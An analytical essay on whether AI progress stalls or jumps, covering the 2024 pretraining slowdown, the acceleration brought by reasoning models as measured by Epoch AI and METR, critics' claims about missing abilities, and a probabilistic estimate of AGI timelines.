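Histories of breakthroughs usually start with the breakthrough and look back at the slow years before it, so they leave out fields that slowed down and stayed slow. Since 1984, for example, the Cyc project has tried to give computers common sense by having people write down millions of facts and rules. No discovery has yet turned that work into a leading approach to AI. The table would look the same even if, for every decade-long stall it lists, there were another that never ended. In that case, only half of such stalls would have led to a jump.

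A jump can also come before a stall. The first Egyptian pyramid was far taller than any earlier building, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146 meters. According to Grace, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. This matters for the average pace because a large step may use up improvements that would otherwise have come later.

Benchmarks can hide jumps as well as exaggerate them. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* suggests that researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. Its example is batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. The 2015 paper that introduced the method lowered the record error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%, even though the method let a network reach the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps.

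The most serious difficulty is in generalizing from one task to AI as a whole. AlphaGo and AlphaFold could each do only one task. If general progress were the average of ten equally important abilities, a ten-year jump in one of them would advance the average by only one year. Stalls would average out in the same way. Chess programs improved steadily throughout Go's slow period, so the average of the two would have been much smoother than Go's history alone.

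AI Impacts considered whether AlphaZero, which learned several games with one method, was a jump in generality. The organization had not measured this and was unsure whether anyone had previously tried hard to improve generality. There is therefore no good historical series for jumps in generality, which matter most here. Stalls and jumps in different areas may also average out less than they used to. Speech, images, Go and chess once relied on separate methods that slowed and improved at different times. Today one family of models is used for a large share of AI work, so a stall or jump in its underlying method would affect many abilities at once.

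## What happened when returns to pretraining fell, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, larger pretraining runs began to disappoint the companies paying for them. This is the best-measured case of its kind so far, because researchers were already scoring every major model on many benchmarks. The best models barely improved in the year after GPT-4. The first reasoning models then brought a jump equal to about nine months of earlier progress, and the best models have since improved more than twice as fast as before.

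### The slowdown in pretraining

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller gains than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had hoped for. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

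By the time of these reports, OpenAI was already selling models that used the next method. It had released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In December it announced that a successor, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult math benchmark on which earlier models had solved about 2%. On that benchmark alone, progress would have looked like a jump.

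Two years later, Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and published figures that confirm the slowdown at OpenAI. The table lists them with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. GPT-3.5's score is from an earlier version of the index.

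| OpenAI model | Released | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147 |

Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 in the year before GPT-4, but by only 0.034 in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Pretraining at OpenAI therefore improved at about a fifth of its earlier pace.

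OpenAI's models kept getting better anyway. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 18 points higher on the index. On Anthropic's version, the gap is 22 points, from 127 to 149, and Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gap. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

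According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study published in April, tests whether progress really sped up. It uses four measures:

- The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them.
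- METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI used its logarithm, because horizons tend to grow by a constant factor.
- A math index combines FrontierMath with easier competition problems.
- WeirdML asks models to write programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems.

Companies don't test every model on the same questions, so the math index needs a way to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

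1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If *a* is 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance. The researchers then chose the abilities and difficulties that best matched all the recorded answers at once.

They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fit best. The other five curved upward. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

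A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only models that set a record, and the main conclusions held each time.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML may not have sped up because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from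 before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

The study gives weaker evidence about the shape and cause of the acceleration. Some of the upward curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data through April could not rule out continuous acceleration. Companies also began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more compute per question within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, though it dated a smaller acceleration in METR's horizons to October. Nobody could have used the two-line curve to predict the acceleration, because fitting the second line requires scores from reasoning models.

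More recent data favor the straight line. In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted both ECI trends and found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. The fit used record-setting models released through June, and its line reaches 165.8 in mid-September. GPT-6 Astra, which was released too late to be included in the fit, scored 166. One model is weak evidence, but continuous acceleration would probably have produced a higher score. If the same pace has continued, the best models of early December 2026 score about 169.

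### The size of the step

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, the older trend line was at 132.6 and the new one began at 137.3. That 4.7-point step equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on data going back to 2021, puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year, which would make the step equal to seven months of progress.

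The faster pace after the initial step mattered much more than the step itself. By mid-September 2026, the best model was about 20 points above the older trend, and the initial step accounted for less than a quarter of that lead. The field advanced about 33 points in two years, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier pace. In the formula *g* + *λ* × *s*, reasoning training produced a modest step (*s*) but more than doubled the pace (*g*). Image recognition followed a similar course after AlexNet.

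In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the value of reasoning training another way, by working out how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this was about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Other tests and pairs of models gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

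At the growth rates used earlier for the Transformer, a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of overall progress, reasonably close to the nine months implied by the ECI. The agreement is reassuring, although the two methods rely on overlapping benchmarks. A gain between 1-fold and 100-fold would represent between zero and almost two years of progress.

Part of this gain requires extra compute every time someone uses the model. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed a roughly threefold gain. With longer thinking, the model produced 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original model.

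Reasoning training started with so little compute that companies could expand it using chips they already had. Raising its share of a company's training compute from 5% to 50%, for example, would give it ten times as much compute without any new chips. This expansion had a limit, so there was reason to expect the faster pace to end soon. By mid-2025, some companies were perhaps already using nearly as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining. Beyond that point, reasoning training could grow no faster than their total compute. If the acceleration had ended there, its lasting effect might have been to put progress less than a year ahead of the old trend. The ECI shows no sign of such a slowdown through September 2026.

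### Greenblatt's forecast and the later time horizons

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw good arguments for expecting a larger leap. He thought models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by about August if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and got their larger training runs to work well. When he reviewed the evidence that month, after the release of GPT-5, models were still well short of eight hours. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but he saw no very large jump.

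He found that progress had sped up. Horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days (about 3.3-fold growth per year), but the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 (3.9-fold) and 135 days in 2025 (6.5-fold). He thought the speed-up could have been a single bump from o3, followed by progress closer to the historical rate. He roughly halved his probability that AI would be able to do all of AI research within three years, and predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

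Progress was faster than Greenblatt expected. He forecast a two-week horizon, or about 80 working hours, around the start of 2028. Counting back at one doubling every 170 days gives about five hours in February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *METR Time Horizons* now puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, half the seven months METR first reported. At the recent rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

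The recent measurements are imprecise. METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues therefore published a new version in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On coding tasks, time horizons were still growing exponentially.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The best models passed through most of the easy range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models,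 so METR's chart probably makes progress before late 2024 look faster than it was. Correcting for this would make the later acceleration larger.

### Pretraining in 2026

Returns to pretraining then recovered, after a slowdown of about two years. OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen below 0.8, and the company began getting groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model at about 0.76. The improvement from GPT-4.5 to that model is more than three times the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a leading company.

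The sharp acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026 may be the closest recent example of a stall followed by a jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is fairly ordinary. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and then train a series of larger models on the chips it had accumulated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, Greg Brockman described GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as the result of a two-year research effort.

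If gw is right, OpenAI's jump came from an overhang of methods and compute and didn't require a new paradigm. The company had been unable to make very large training runs work. That kind of engineering problem can hold back one company while its competitors continue, so the whole industry need not stall.

The ECI did not jump in 2026. In a December 5 note, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain why the trend in loss broke while the capability indexes continued as before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes this as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Alternatively, the gains from reasoning training may have been shrinking while better pretraining made up the difference. Public data can't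 distinguish between these explanations.

### A change that spread from company to company

The acceleration of late 2024 came mostly from OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that Anthropic's models showed no acceleration in late 2024. Theirs came about a year later and was similar in size. Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and then by about 21 points a year until June 2026.

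He suspects that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training, but at different times. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with AI development. Outsiders can't easily judge that explanation, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

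If nostalgebraist is right, this delay helps explain why the industry's trend has been so straight since 2024. OpenAI led for about a year after adopting reasoning training, and then Anthropic sped up and took the lead. If every company had adopted the method in the same month, the first step might have looked about the same, but the later gains would probably have come sooner.

### Which reading fits best

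The long-stall reading fits this episode worst. Progress slowed only briefly, and it did so before the news reports. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and the best model of February 2024 scored only 0.3 points more, partly because GPT-4 had been so far ahead that its competitors spent much of that year catching up.

The first reasoning models put the field back roughly where the earlier pace would have taken it. In the version of the index that includes GPT-3.5, the score rose by 7.2 points in the year before GPT-4. At that rate, it would have reached 136.6 in September 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.4. The match is partly luck, since GPT-3.5's score could be wrong by more than ten points, but it is what we would expect if a new paradigm took over as returns to the old one fell.

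"Hand-off with acceleration" is probably the best description of what happened. The later pace of progress was double the earlier one, whereas a pure hand-off would have left it unchanged. The stall-then-jump reading correctly predicts that progress will exceed the old trend after a discovery, but it also predicts that most of the gain will come quickly. Most of this gain came over two years as companies expanded and improved the new method.

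This is only one case, however. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that successors arrive on time 90% of the time or only 30% of the time. One timely arrival should raise their confidence in the first possibility from 50% to 75%, so a long stall next time would still be quite possible. The speed-ups at OpenAI and Anthropic probably came from the same discovery, so they count as one case.

The acceleration is also clearest where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics and programming dominate three of Epoch AI's measures, and companies have trained their models heavily in both. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined in 2025 showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. For example, models improved little at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful,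 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI may have progressed much less on ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

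Reasoning training was unusually easy to adopt because it built on pretraining. Companies could keep their models, chips, software and staff, and test the idea for a small fraction of what they had already spent on pretraining. A discovery that replaced LLMs would have to compete with them from the start, and companies might be much slower to recognize its value.

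## Whether further progress needs another discovery

The stall and stall-then-jump readings hold only if present methods slow down well before AGI and only a discovery can restart progress. Almost everyone expects AGI to differ from today's LLMs in some way, but people disagree about whether companies can get there by extending present methods with more compute, better data, longer memory and more reinforcement learning. If they can, the long waits estimated earlier may not matter.

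### The AI100 report on the limits of scaling

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge, a professor at Oxford, chaired the panel of 12 that wrote the third report, published on November 10, 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel thinks the next gains will come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

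This supports the premise less than it seems to, because "smarter algorithms" could mean a discovery or a long series of refinements. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's takeaways. One is that the shortage of data and compute is shifting the frontier toward reasoning, which is the change that began in 2024. The last is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. The panel describes something close to one source of progress taking over from another, and it doesn't forecast a stall.

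In April, another Stanford publication, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026), described AI capability as accelerating. Both publications could be right, because one source of growth can shrink while another more than makes up for it. Pretraining also recovered at OpenAI in 2026, which makes it harder to argue that scaling has reached a permanent limit.

### The abilities said to be missing

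Critics of LLMs mostly rely on a different argument. They name abilities that people have and that they think more scale won't supply.

Learning continuously from experience is probably the most often mentioned missing ability. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can write notes and reread them, but after a thousand days on a job it is still the same network with a larger file of notes, whereas a person would have become better at the job. Genewein and colleagues think present methods can be extended to fix this. Steven Byrnes disagrees, and his forecast of a sudden takeoff depends on LLMs falling short.

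Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that no AI is close to being able to, for example, write a business plan, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects that LLMs never will be, no matter how developers extend them with images, reinforcement learning or supporting software. He doesn't defend this belief there, and he says he could be wrong.

Byrnes gave some of his reasons in February 2026 on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. He thinks LLMs get most of their power from imitating what people did in similar situations, so they struggle more the further a task is from their training data. He thinks the brain relies on reinforcement learning and planning instead. Shapira objected that novelty no longer seems like much of a barrier if LLMs can program almost anything. Byrnes replied that there is so much code on the internet that most programming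 resembles something in it. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, since he could explain almost any success afterward by pointing to a similar example in the training data.

Yann LeCun emphasizes learning from few examples. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he considers LLMs excellent at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but poorly suited to the less predictable physical world. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models," systems that predict the consequences of actions, at his startup AMI Labs.

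LeCun also says that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He has argued for years that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as a large LLM gets from text, about 10^14 bytes (16,000 waking hours at 2 megabytes a second). But people born blind also reach human-level intelligence, so that much visual data can't be essential. And the leading LLMs already learn from images as well as text, so even if LeCun is right about text alone, AGI may not need a new paradigm.

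The teenage driver is a harder case for LLM developers. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice partly because they have spent sixteen years seeing and moving. LeCun takes this to mean that AI needs a world model first, but someone who believes in present methods could conclude that it needs much more pretraining on video.

Gary Marcus committed himself to the most explicit test in December 2024, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. The list also includes the most demanding form of concept formation, making Nobel-caliber discoveries that shift a paradigm. If AI can do eight of the ten by the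 end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000, so the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident that AI will succeed.

| Critic | Ability emphasized | Test | Difficulty with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Handling novel situations and building up knowledge over years | Found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year, unaided | Very few people could pass, and the result would take years |
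| LeCun | Learning about the physical world from little practice | A car that can drive anywhere, and robots that need no training for a task | Also depends on hardware and very high reliability |
| Marcus | General ability, including new concepts | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Requires at least two of the four tasks set at the level of the best humans |

A system that did both tasks in LeCun's examples would answer his complaint, though he did not offer them as a formal test. Passing any of the three tests would be strong evidence against the premise, but failing them would be much weaker evidence for it, because an AI could fail for years while present methods were still improving steadily.

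### Limits that AI has already passed

In September 2024, Marcus criticized an OpenAI employee for misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came 26 months later. Häggström (2026) points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that many others shared his doubts. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

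Critics have also had to revise their views because of LLMs' progress on long software tasks. Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau, but in February 2026 he told Shapira that "plateau" was the wrong word, and that the abilities of current LLMs would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. The longest time horizon was then about 12 hours, and horizons have kept growing since.

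Byrnes now compares LLMs to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess without getting better at anything else. He argues that a rising trend shows progress only on what it measures. This is a good objection to extending a benchmark curve to AGI, but a weaker one against trends that combine many kinds of task. Even those trends mostly cover work that a computer can check, and AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research, where somebody has to judge whether a result is worth having.

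Marcus (2026) makes a similar argument about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He calls the proof amazing but points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the AI for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalize to much else.

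The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of this argument. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and work with ordinary language. Marcus's points about the human guidance and the proof checker are stronger, because both helped in deciding what was worth pursuing, which is the part of research that AI still does worst.

AI has also made progress on learning in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small game-like worlds whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it in September 2026, or 99% with extra software connecting the model to the test. It surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. This doesn't win Marcus's bet, which involves real video games, but it comes close to what one of the bet's ten tasks demands. Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had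 yet done any of the ten.

Several limits critics once named have therefore turned out to be temporary, which is a reason to trust a new list less. The premise could still be true, because some abilities, such as writing good fiction, have improved little, and a single ability that LLMs never acquire could keep them short of AGI.

### Small changes that add up to a new paradigm

Marcus has urged researchers for nearly a decade to combine neural networks with symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of how things are arranged and what actions do. GPT-6 Astra wrote such descriptions while solving ARC-AGI-3, recording each puzzle's state in a compact notation and working out what every control did. Marcus called this extraordinarily vindicating, though he said nobody knew how robust the ability was.

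If he is right about what Astra does, part of the missing ingredient arrived as a feature of a new OpenAI model, and progress didn't have to stop first. Historians might later disagree about whether LLMs with reasoning training, memory, tools and symbolic models were a new paradigm or whether LLMs turned out to be enough, but the pace of progress would be the same in both accounts. Someone forecasting a stall therefore needs to believe that the missing piece can't arrive gradually, which is a narrower premise than "AGI won't be an LLM".

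Small efficiency gains can add up. In the training contest described earlier, the average innovation made training 14% faster. Matching the 77-fold advantage that the Transformer may have had in 2017 would take 33 such innovations if their gains didn't overlap, and more in practice because they do. It is harder to say whether small changes can add up to a new ability. Continuous learning might come from a combination of better memory, more frequent retraining and models that choose what to study. Or each might help a little but leave the basic problem unsolved, as decades of adding rules did for expert systems.

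### What AI researchers think

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

That is a clear majority, but respondents weren't asked whether AGI needs another discovery. Some of the 76% probably doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI but expect a few years of ordinary refinements to supply what is missing. The survey is also more than a year and a half old, and most of the evidence of faster progress with reasoning models has appeared since.

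People who work on AI safety seem to lean the other way. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of those in alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks many of them would agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways before then, but that they answer every other question as though no change were coming. If he is right, the apparent consensus could depend heavily on how the question is asked.

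### Results from other methods

The best measured result from LeCun's research program is a theory paper with experiments. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) takes two views of the same thing and learns to predict its internal summary of one from its summary of the other, so unlike an LLM, it doesn't have to predict the exact words. LeCun applies the same reasoning to images. He told a computer-vision conference in September 2026 that predicting pixels is the wrong problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese report of the talk.

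*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) examines whether models trained on text and models trained on images come to represent the world in the same way. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters matched the internal representations of two leading image models better than any LLM tested, including one with 72 billion parameters. To match them equally well, JEPAs needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction on the same text. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, attributes the study to LeCun and Randall Balestriero.

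A 42-fold saving would be a major discovery if it held for general ability. So far it has been shown only for agreement with image models, which is very different from writing software or controlling a robot. The paper also proves that next-word prediction is a JEPA with badly chosen views (parts of a single document), and that LLMs agree more with image models as they grow. These results suggest that LLMs learn about the world inefficiently, but they give little support to the claim that LLMs can't learn about it at all.

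Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and programs instead of neural networks, has produced a smaller but striking result. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules to explain the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public problems in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, for $0.000035 per problem. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either did alone. Case and Danger hope LLMs will become neural-symbolic hybrids, and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic methods.

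Neither result comes close to replacing LLMs. A modest first result doesn't rule out a large discovery, since the original Transformer paper was mostly about translation and would have looked narrow too. But both methods could probably be added to existing systems, which would make a gradual transition more likely.

### Giving the premise a probability

Nobody can be sure whether AGI needs another discovery, so a forecaster should give the premise a probability, *p*, and apply the waiting-time estimates only to that share. The chance of AGI within *t* years is then

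(1 − *p*) × *A*(*t*) + *p* × *B*(*t*)

where *A* is the chance if present methods suffice and *B* is the chance if they don't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI needs one more discovery as large as the Transformer. If present methods are enough, they give AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years. If not, they allow two years for the new method to mature, so the discovery has to come within eight years. By Lindy's formula, the chance of that is 8/17, or 47%. The overall chance of AGI within ten years is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 47%, or about 56%.

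Treating the premise as certain would have given 47%, so the mistake is fairly small over a decade, but it matters more for long waits. The chance of waiting more than 81 years for the discovery was 10%, but the chance that a missing discovery delays AGI that long is only 6%. The earlier 31% chance of a gap of more than ten years between the end of the present trend and the next discovery becomes a 19% chance of a stall that long, if such stalls happen only when present methods fall short. Forecasts of a jump should be lowered in the same way. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that LLMs fall short, and a 50% chance of Byrnes's scenario if they do, should give the scenario a 30% chance overall.

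The value of *p* should also change with the evidence. Suppose the present trend has a 50% chance of lasting two more years if AGI needs a discovery, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If the trend lasts, *p* falls from 60% to 45%. If it breaks, *p* rises to 88%.

Even with *p* close to 1, the wait could be short if the missing discovery is no larger than reasoning training. In an exchange that Häggström relates, someone suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was resolved early because it was easier than expected. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, agreed that this was possible, but said that much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier to find than expected too.
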